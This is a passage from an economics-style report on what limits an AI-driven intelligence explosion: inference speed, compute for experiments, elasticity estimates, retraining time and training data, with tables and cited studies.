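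2. One reading can serve about 300 users before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. With only ten users, each token would cost 30 times as much and arrive no sooner.
3. To go faster, a company can split the model across several chips, so that each reads only a part. The chips then have to combine their results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers, or 320 times per token.
4. Each of these exchanges takes longer as the number of chips grows.

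Erdil's simplest formula gives these speeds:

| H100 chips | Reading memory (milliseconds) | Exchanging results (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Real systems also have other delays, and the exchanges carry data for every user, so fast services usually have to serve fewer users per chip.

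For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil finds that top speed rises with the cube root of memory speed and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Memory has to become eight times faster to double a model's speed, and a model four times as large runs half as fast. If the first AI that can replace the best researchers is much larger than today's models, it will probably think more slowly than they do.

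Speculative decoding can speed up a model's writing. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which can roughly double the speed at the same cost if each drafted token has an 80% chance of passing. Long texts make writing slower and more expensive. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of text, Mistral Large 2, another open model, has to read 36 gigabytes of stored data for every token it writes. The reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, however many users share the chips.

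Companies can generate tokens very cheaply if they don't need them quickly. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the cost of running the open model DeepSeek-R1 at $0.26 per million output tokens on 96 chips that serve many users together. A smaller system costs $9.41 per million, even when a hundred users share it at only 6 tokens a second each. A company with 200,000 AI researchers could easily keep a large system busy, but it would lose some of the savings if it wanted all of them to think fast.

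Prices give a rough idea of how much more it costs to run a model faster. In February 2026 Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also offers up to 2.5 times the speed, but the price for GPT-6 Astra only doubles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $50 per million output tokens, and Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists $100.

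Suppose these prices reflect the chips each service uses. At double the price, a company with a fixed number of chips gets half as many tokens. Since each copy writes 2.5 times as fast, the company can run only a fifth as many copies, or 200,000 instead of a million. If λ is 0.3, having fewer copies cuts output by a factor of 1.6, but the extra speed still leaves a net gain of about 50%. At six times the price, the company could run only a fifteenth as many copies and would gain about 11%. If λ is 0.5, it would gain about 12% at double the price and lose about 35% at six times the price.

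This calculation ignores time spent waiting for experiments, which would reduce the benefit of speed. Prices include profit, and may be high partly because fast chips are scarce. Still, the calculation suggests that a company with a million copies would do better to run fewer, faster ones if the cost is moderate and large teams waste much of their effort.

### What speed can and can't shorten

Speed helps most with long chains of reasoning. A million-token argument takes about five hours at 54 tokens a second, but only 22 minutes at 750.

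Thinking faster also makes coordination easier. Four thousand researchers working at 50 times human speed can do as much thinking as 200,000 working at human speed, with far fewer colleagues to keep informed. Each one can also carry a piece of work further before handing it over.

Human review, already the bottleneck for code at Anthropic, gets no faster unless people trust a fast AI to do the reviewing.

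OpenAI says its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is letting them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. This is plausible for experiments that consist mostly of a model writing text or using tools. Ultrafast wouldn't shorten training that runs overnight on other chips, and OpenAI gives no measurements of how common each kind of experiment is.

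Training runs and physical processes, such as growing cells or building a chip factory, do not speed up when researchers think faster. To a researcher who thinks 50 times faster than a person, a three-month training run would seem to last twelve and a half years. Greenblatt and Lifland caution that, despite the impression their table gives, AutomatedCorp could not train a model for five years on 50,000 chips. It would have to do the same training in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be divided among that many.

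Faster thinking may not increase the number of projects a company finishes. Suppose each project takes a human team 60 days of thinking and 40 days of experiments, and the experiments use all of the company's experiment chips. The chips can then support about nine projects a year. Human teams can reach that number by taking turns, with some thinking while another uses the chips. Researchers who think 50 times faster would also finish about nine, but they could do them almost one after another, with each project building on the last. A human team could complete only three or four projects in sequence in a year.

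## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

A company whose experiment chips are always busy can finish more projects only if each project uses less compute. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller size, or work out an answer without running anything. A million AI researchers might make research hundreds of times faster if they can save a great deal of compute in these ways, but otherwise most of them will be waiting for the same chips.

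### What experiments are for and what they cost

Researchers run experiments because they can't yet predict from theory how a change will affect a model. Even the results of earlier experiments can mislead them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much training compute each of several known improvements saved. Multiplied together, the savings should have made training 21.7 times more efficient. When the team combined the improvements in one model, training became only 7.9 times more efficient, presumably because some of their effects overlapped.

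AI companies spend a lot on finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running its models for users. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company knows how much went to experiments alone. The totals are also uncertain because they rely on investor documents that included forecasts for the end of the year.

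Some of this compute may be easy to recover. Denain and Wu note that chips tend to do less useful work during research than during a final training run, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. Digital researchers who worked around the clock and made fewer mistakes could cut this waste. But if the chips do useful work half the time, eliminating all the waste would only double the number of experiments.

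### A formula for the limit

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe production with two inputs. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress, with today's pace as 1.
- L is research labour and K is experiment compute, each relative to today's amount.
- α is the weight on labour, between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a small percentage increase in either input helps equally today.
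- ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits output. The limit follows from holding K at 1 and α at 0.5 while labour grows:

1. The formula becomes Y = (0.5L^ρ + 0.5)^(1/ρ).
2. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows.
3. Y therefore approaches 0.5^(1/ρ), which equals 2^(−1/ρ).
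4. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.5, it is 2², or 4 times.

When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the two inputs. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, it is Y = L^0.55 × K^0.45. The pace has no cap in this version, because every doubling of labour raises it by 46%.

| Increase in research labour, with compute fixed | Pace if ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | Pace if ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Pace with Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) |
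|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 24 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 4 | 32 | No cap |

The three versions give similar answers for a tenfold increase in labour but very different ones for a millionfold increase, so we can't learn much about a huge increase from evidence on small ones. L includes only useful labour, so a million copies that duplicate one another's work add much less than the bottom rows show.

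Even without a cap, a shortage of experiments makes it harder for progress to accelerate. If doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 46%, then r, the returns to research, has to be above about 1.8 instead of 1. Forethought's range for r, from 0.5 to 2, already includes a reduction for compute. If σ is below 1, progress eventually slows even with a high r, because research effort approaches its cap while ideas keep getting harder to find.

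The cap depends on ρ, and most estimates of ρ come from outside AI. In warning of a compute bottleneck, Epoch AI writers cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put σ at 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That value would limit AI research to five or six times its present pace. According to Forethought, estimates of ρ across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to caps of roughly 2 to 100 times the present pace.

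### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ using data from AI companies instead of factories. They collected fewer than 30 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024.

The method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of people and compute that will get its research done. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per worker, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. In the model, σ is the percentage by which compute per worker rises when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages.

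The data needed a good deal of guesswork:

- Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- The price of compute was the cost of renting the chips that each company was probably using.
- Research compute was the weakest figure. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year, because of one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

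They then estimated σ in two ways. The first uses workers and research compute as the inputs and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages would lead a company to use about six times as much compute per worker. If that is right, thinking can replace compute quite easily.

The second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

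The results differ because compute got cheaper while frontier models got bigger. If an hour on a chip becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much compute, a trial at a hundredth of full size costs ten times as much as before. If the company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, the first version of the economic model treats this as replacing people with a cheaper substitute, while the second treats it as paying more for trials the company can't do without.

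One reason to prefer the second version is that adding training compute to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But this version also relies more on the weakest data. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

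The results were similar when the analysis used only DeepMind's data, left out 2024, or included only the years since 2020. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, so I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

The question was still open a year later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls the evidence on compute mixed. It says the limited data would rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

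### Davidson's case for a high limit

In the Forethought note that quotes the Epoch AI writers, Tom Davidson gives many reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of only about two in the economic studies, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Another is that the studies measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

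Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, replacing average researchers with the best human ones would already speed up progress by more than the maximum factor of 4 that ρ = −0.5 implies.

He also points out that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because they might need experiments to find out which ways work best.

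Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the computing power each one needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. When both inputs double, the formula gives twice the output whatever the value of ρ, so a fixed stock of chips no longer implies a fixed cap on output.

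A sceptic could reply, as the commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post did, that only near-frontier experiments count. If a developer uses every efficiency gain to build a more capable model, it can run no more of these experiments than before. But it could hold the model's ability steady for a while, much as Greenblatt suggested aiming for a smaller model, and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments. It could then build more capable models once its software was much more efficient. This would work if improvements found at one level of ability still helped at the next.

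### What the past ten years show

The enormous growth in compute since AlexNet, which Greenblatt and Lifland cite, also seems to count against a low σ. The number of researchers has grown far less, and the formula limits the gains from extra compute as well as from extra labour. If σ was 0.67 and the two inputs had equal weight in 2012, the added compute alone could have raised the pace of progress at most fourfold. Companies would then have had little reason to keep buying more compute for research, but they did.

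This is good evidence against a low σ for raw compute, though compute may have been unusually scarce in 2012. It is only weak evidence about near-frontier experiments. Davidson argues that these became scarcer, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He writes that progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past ten years if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, and that it did not slow.

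That argument depends on how researchers measure progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain may come from applying a few old discoveries at ever larger scales. Progress could then look steady even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

Davidson also thinks the caps from economics are implausibly low. He imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving today. They could improve every part of the code, design far better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He finds it implausible that they would speed up progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than 30-fold. He therefore expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

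AI researchers might also improve AI in ways that need few large experiments, such as giving an existing model better tools and instructions. Only one of these methods has to work for research to stay fast, but no one has yet shown that any of them could replace training better models for long.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. He expects the bottleneck to matter little at first if ρ is between −0.2 and 0. But with equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour gives about 10 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. A year of research at today's pace could then take about five weeks in the first case and less than two in the second.

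### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked each to imagine that AI had replaced every employee of their company with 30 equally skilled copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, multiplying the company's research labour by 900. The copies ran on their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

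The researchers' answers varied widely, and they stressed how uncertain they were.

| Researcher | Progress in the scenario | Speedup | Gain from running experiments at a smaller size where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 times | 10 times |
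| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times | Very large, but no figure |
| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times | 15 to 20% |

With 900 times as much labour, the constant-elasticity formula gives a speedup of about 4 if ρ is −0.5 and about 10 if it is −0.2. Four of the five researchers therefore expected a stronger bottleneck than Davidson does. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because 30 copies of each employee would duplicate some work and so add less than 30 times as much useful labour.

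Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. They disagreed about whether better planning could help much. One thought skilled people already choose experiments well, and that random variation in results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better planners could run far more of the valuable ones.

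Researchers also disagreed about small experiments. Coding time usually limits how many a company runs, so AI could make them much more common. But one researcher warned that some methods work only on large models. For example, training with human feedback helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on GPT-2 might have dropped it.

Researcher 5's estimates are hard to reconcile with one another. This researcher expected gains of 5 to 20% each from removing bugs, designing experiments better, running them at a smaller size and setting better priorities. Together these would make experiments only about 1.5 times faster. For a speedup of 5 to 10 times, most of the gain would have to come from faster coding and analysis, but most of the group thought running experiments was the main constraint.

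Five people are too few to represent the field, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. It thinks their views best reflect those of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Even so, four of the five expected speedups of no more than 10 times.

### What small experiments can reveal

The largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured depended on model size. If improvements instead worked equally well at every size, researchers could test all of them on small models and run a vast number of tests on a fixed stock of chips.

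One study compared LSTMs (an older kind of network), early transformers and modern transformers as language models. The modern changes to the transformer, such as a different way of recording word order, saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size tested. The switch from LSTMs to transformers saved more as models grew, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

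By extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, they estimated how much each change contributed to progress since 2012:

- The switch to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold.
- A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text cut it another 3.7-fold.
- Improvements that work equally well at any size cut it 2.6-fold.

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, roughly half the total in the earlier version of the study that Tadepalli drew on. As in that version, the total gain is much smaller with less compute, and would be only about 20-fold at about a millionth of the amount. A developer that knew all of these ideas but acquired no more chips after 2012 would therefore have missed most of the benefit.

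Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate far beyond the transformers they trained, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. Their total would change a great deal if the trends didn't hold at larger sizes. They also leave out reasoning models and most of the progress since 2023.

They conclude that a shortage of compute could make important ideas harder to discover, because such ideas may show only modest gains on small models. The history of the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data supports this. Kaplan and colleagues published an early version in 2020 that put too much compute into larger models, partly because they had fitted it to small ones. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022.

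However, the study needed only very small models to detect that the advantage of transformers grows with scale. It trained several sizes and measured the trend. Patient AI researchers could do this for every promising idea, but they would still miss ideas that show no benefit until models are large.

Another approach is to look at how much compute past discoveries needed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

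Many of the 36 improvements needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours. A quarter of the improvements used almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, so checking them didn't require long training runs. Some of those still needed many chips at once for a short time.

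Barnett also estimated that about half of the improvements would still have been possible if no project had been able to use more compute than GPT-2's training used, or more than eight H100s. That half includes the transformer, which by Gundlach and colleagues' figures was worth far more than all the other improvements they measured. So the most valuable discovery took little compute to make, although developers needed a great deal to get its full benefit.

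The published experiments used only part of the compute needed to make these discoveries. Barnett counts neither the failed attempts before a successful paper nor most of the later work that showed an idea still helped at full size. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to use them for both. His figures also leave out unpublished discoveries at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those discoveries may have used much more compute.

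Compute per discovery is rising too, and grew about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant amount. If this continued, a typical improvement of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, about 25,000 times as much as the original transformer's experiments. But the training compute of notable AI models grew faster, at about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures cited by Gundlach and colleagues. If researchers always had to test ideas at the same fraction of full size, the two should have grown at similar rates. The difference suggests that researchers have learned to do more with relatively small experiments, although many of the papers may come from people who couldn't afford larger ones.

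The NanoGPT speed competition is a reason for caution about relying on small models alone. METR (2026) traced where the ideas behind its records came from. Training became 31 times faster in total, with ideas imported from elsewhere contributing a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and newly invented ones only 1.6. Competitors could try changes quickly and cheaply, but most of their gains came from research that others had already done. New inventions became more common in the later records, after competitors had used up many of the imported ideas.

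### Experiments that could settle the question

Epoch AI argues that more statistical analysis of old data will add little, and proposes three kinds of experiment to test the disputed assumptions directly.

The first would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han have published such a test on fairly small models. According to OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they used the model designs that open developers published each year from 2019 to 2025 to separate gains due to data from gains due to better models. They found that data contributed more.

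Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from better data, which would change what AI researchers have to do. AI can write, check and filter text by itself using inference compute, but finding out which text produces a better model usually requires training a model on it. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects limits on data to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

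The second proposal is to test how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues did some of this, but only for known improvements and very small models. Repeating it at full size would be expensive, because checking one idea on a frontier model could take a whole frontier training run. Only a few companies have enough chips, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

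The third would test the bottleneck most directly. The organisers would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many improvements each group found. If those with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many, better thinking could probably replace a lot of experiments. Nobody seems to have published a trial like this at an AI company.

The closest substitute may be another analysis of the NanoGPT competition. METR (2026) compared what people and AI agents achieve on the same budget, counting human labour, the agents' tokens and the compute for experiments. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on preliminary runs, METR estimated that people are better value than agents above a budget threshold between zero and $3,000.

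This comparison puts thinking and experiments into one budget, so it can't show how well one replaces the other. The same contest could show this if the organisers gave some groups of agents more tokens and others more experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that σ falls as models grow, and repeating the contest with larger models would test that.

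## What it costs to train a new model on each turn of the loop

An improvement speeds up the loop only once the AI systems doing the research use it. Suppose experiments show that a new training method would produce much better AI researchers from the same compute. A company's million copies will still run the old model until the company has trained a new one. If that takes three months, the copies get no better for three months, however quickly they discovered the method.

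### Improvements that can skip the full run

Some improvements reach the AI researchers much sooner than others:

- Cheaper inference. Engineers can rewrite the code that runs a model, or store its parameters with fewer digits, and the same chips can then run more copies.
- Better tools around the model. These include clearer instructions, search tools and software that divides a job among several agents. Engineers call this software a scaffold.
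- Later-stage training. The company takes a finished base model and trains it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to coding problems.
- Better initial training. A new basic design usually means starting again with random parameters and repeating months of calculation.

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson treats the first two kinds, and perhaps some later-stage training, as taking effect at once. A company that halves the cost of inference can double its AI workforce within days, but it gains nothing from halving the cost of training until the next run.

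Developers have improved their models a lot without training new base models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first model in more than a year with a completely new base, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-5 and the other models released between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 apparently improved by other means. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, models that reason before answering have improved about two to three times as fast as models that don't. The faster progress began around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more inference compute. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

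In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that the quickest improvements could sustain a loop by themselves. An agent might redesign its own scaffold in seconds, while better initial training takes months and a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades. But an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold still relies on the same model, so Ord expects it to run out of useful changes quickly.

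### How long a run takes

The length of a training run is the compute it needs divided by the speed the chips achieve. Suppose a company trains a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the 200,000 chips from the earlier example, which have a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If the chips reach 40% of that peak, they perform 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and the run takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

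During those 72 days, the chips can't run other experiments or the 4 million AI researchers from the earlier example. The training run uses as much compute as 500 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each.

The company may not use the new model as soon as the run ends, either. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. The company could use the model for its own research sooner, but it would then have less time for safety testing.

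The simplest way to shorten a run is to stop earlier and accept a weaker model. The table shows how much more efficient training would have to become for a shorter run to match the 72-day model. The last two columns show how long researchers would take to achieve that gain, first at roughly the recent pace of software progress and then at a pace six times faster.

| Length of run | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain needed | Time to find it if efficiency doubles every six months | Time if it doubles every month |
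|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | None | None | None |
| 36 days | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 times | 6 months | 1 month |
| 18 days | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 4 times | 12 months | 2 months |
| 7 days | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | 20 months | 3.3 months |

A company that cut its training runs to a week would lose the equivalent of 20 months of software progress at the recent pace. If AI made research much faster, the loss would equal only about three months of progress at the new pace.

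If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the developer can either train an equally good model in 36 days or keep the run at 72 days and get a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train with the old methods.

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date faces a similar choice. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, but waiting allows it to use better methods. If progress is exponential at a steady rate g, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* puts the best length for a training run at 1/g. Epoch AI later calculated this as about 8.6 months, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. If the stock of chips were fixed and software efficiency doubled every month, the same formula would give about 44 days. In a self-improvement loop the best length might be shorter still,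 because a model finished early can start helping with the next one.

Developers would have to reverse the trend toward longer training runs to get there. Training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

They could also shorten a run by using more chips, but only up to a point. The software has to update the model's parameters after each batch of text before starting the next, and within each batch the data has to pass through the model's layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run could be if it had to finish in three months. With 2024 technology, runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP would start to lose a lot of time to moving data. Specialised connections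 between chips could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰. Above about 10³¹, no number of chips could finish the run in time.

The 72-day run is far below these limits, but the 10²⁹ FLOP that Forethought suggests for the first expert-level AI is not. The limits would also be lower for a one-month run, because there would be time for fewer batches in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to raise the limits by no more than a factor of 100. To go beyond that, researchers would need to find ways to train with larger batches or with models that have fewer, wider layers.

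### What generation time does to growth

Many mathematical models of RSI treat progress as continuous, as if AI researchers could use each small improvement the moment they found it. In August 2026 Ord modelled what happens if improvements arrive in separate generations instead, tracking how much each generation adds and how long it takes.

Suppose each generation doubles AI's ability and takes three months. After a year, ability has doubled four times and is 16 times as high as at the start. After two years it is 256 times as high. This is ordinary exponential growth, though very fast.

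Now suppose each generation still doubles ability but takes half as long as the last. The first takes 3 months, the second 1.5, the third 0.75, and so on. These times never add up to more than six months, however many generations there are, so in this model ability grows without limit within six months.

Growth can also fall between these two, as it would if every generation took three months but the first multiplied ability by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16.

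| Pattern | Ability after 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every three months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Growing gains every three months | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 69 billion |
| Doubling in half the time of the last generation | 2 | No finite limit | No finite limit | No finite limit |

The second pattern is faster than exponential because the doubling time of ability keeps shrinking towards zero. But ability always stays finite, because only eight generations fit into two years and each adds a finite amount. The growth models that economists usually apply to RSI don't allow this combination. In them, ability A grows at a rate proportional to some power of A, and any power above 1 makes A infinite by a fixed date. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth is faster than exponential but A never becomes infinite. Only a narrow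 range of formulas behaves this way in continuous models, but Ord shows that if generations can't become arbitrarily short, ability stays finite under all faster-than-exponential growth.

Ord proves that ability becomes infinite by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and ability eventually passes every finite level. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since adding the same small amount each time would be enough if generation times shrank fast enough.

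Even if each generation takes less time to train than the last, the total time can grow without limit. This happens if the first takes three months, the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on. At that rate, ten generations take about nine months, and a thousand take almost two years.

Ord traces an early version of the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the research that makes chips faster. If chip speed first doubles in two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The whole series adds up to four years, not counting the time to make each new generation of chips.

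Ord thinks every kind of loop probably has some minimum length. Suppose the first generation takes three months, each one after that is 10% shorter, and none can take less than a month. If every generation doubles ability, growth speeds up for about 21 months and then settles at one doubling a month. Without the minimum, ability in this model would become infinite after 30 months.

The loop could be fast even without infinite growth, since doubling once a month is about a 4,000-fold gain each year. A million AI researchers could also make each generation a much bigger improvement, even if they couldn't shorten training runs.

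Release dates are a poor guide to generation time. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos only two months after that. But a company can develop several models at once, so it could release one every month even if each took six months to develop. The model released in May might then have contributed nothing to the one released in June. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, with separate figures for initial training and later reinforcement learning.

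### How much retraining would delay an explosion

Davidson estimated the delay in two ways in what Forethought calls a rough research note. The first is a short calculation. Leaving out training time, he guesses that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. (This corresponds to an r, or returns to research, of 1.25.)

For the whole loop to go twice as fast, the company would also have to halve the length of its training runs. It could use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace would then double after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer. The extra doubling would make a much bigger difference if the pace would otherwise have doubled after a single doubling of efficiency.

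This calculation assumes that training that needs half the compute takes half the time, which requires dividing the remaining work among all the chips. It also assumes that research and training alternate, although a company would normally keep doing research while a model trained.

The second estimate comes from a pair of spreadsheet models. Both begin just after a company has used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all its research. In one, the company uses all the chips from that training run to look for better algorithms, and the AI benefits from each discovery immediately. In the other, the company uses half the chips to look for better algorithms and half to continue training the AI. Davidson also tried a version in which the first training run took 30 days. The table shows how many months pass in each model before software becomes infinitely good.

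| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the spreadsheets, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially take 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if they initially take 30 days. The delay is much longer than the 20% in the first calculation because the spreadsheets start with research suddenly fully automated and training runs still long. The first calculation assumes that automation comes gradually and that companies shorten their training runs along the way.

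Davidson concludes that having to retrain models wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. He also concludes that it makes an explosion in less than ten months unlikely, unless leading training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large.

The threefold delay could be too high, because some of it comes from giving half the chips to training, which would slow research even if nobody had to wait for a new model. It could also be too low, because the AI in the spreadsheet keeps what it learned in earlier training, while a real company that changed its model's basic design might have to start again. The dates for infinite software also assume that improvements can reach the AI continuously. If Ord is right about a minimum generation time, growth would settle into a steady exponential before those dates.

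### New data and training environments

A training run also needs data. DePue estimates in *A Stargate for Data* that people have published only about 300 trillion tokens of useful text. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would use about 40 trillion tokens. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use almost 600 trillion, about twice DePue's estimate.

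A shortage of text matters less if the stock of chips is fixed. Software progress includes getting models to learn the same skills from less data, and researchers can use the same text in many experiments. In its 2026 paper on data, Forethought therefore doesn't expect the shortage to delay a software intelligence explosion.

Good practice tasks may be harder to get. For reinforcement learning, developers build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a program scores the model's work. One might contain faulty software and tests that a repair must pass. DePue thinks developers are quickly running out of tasks that are hard enough.

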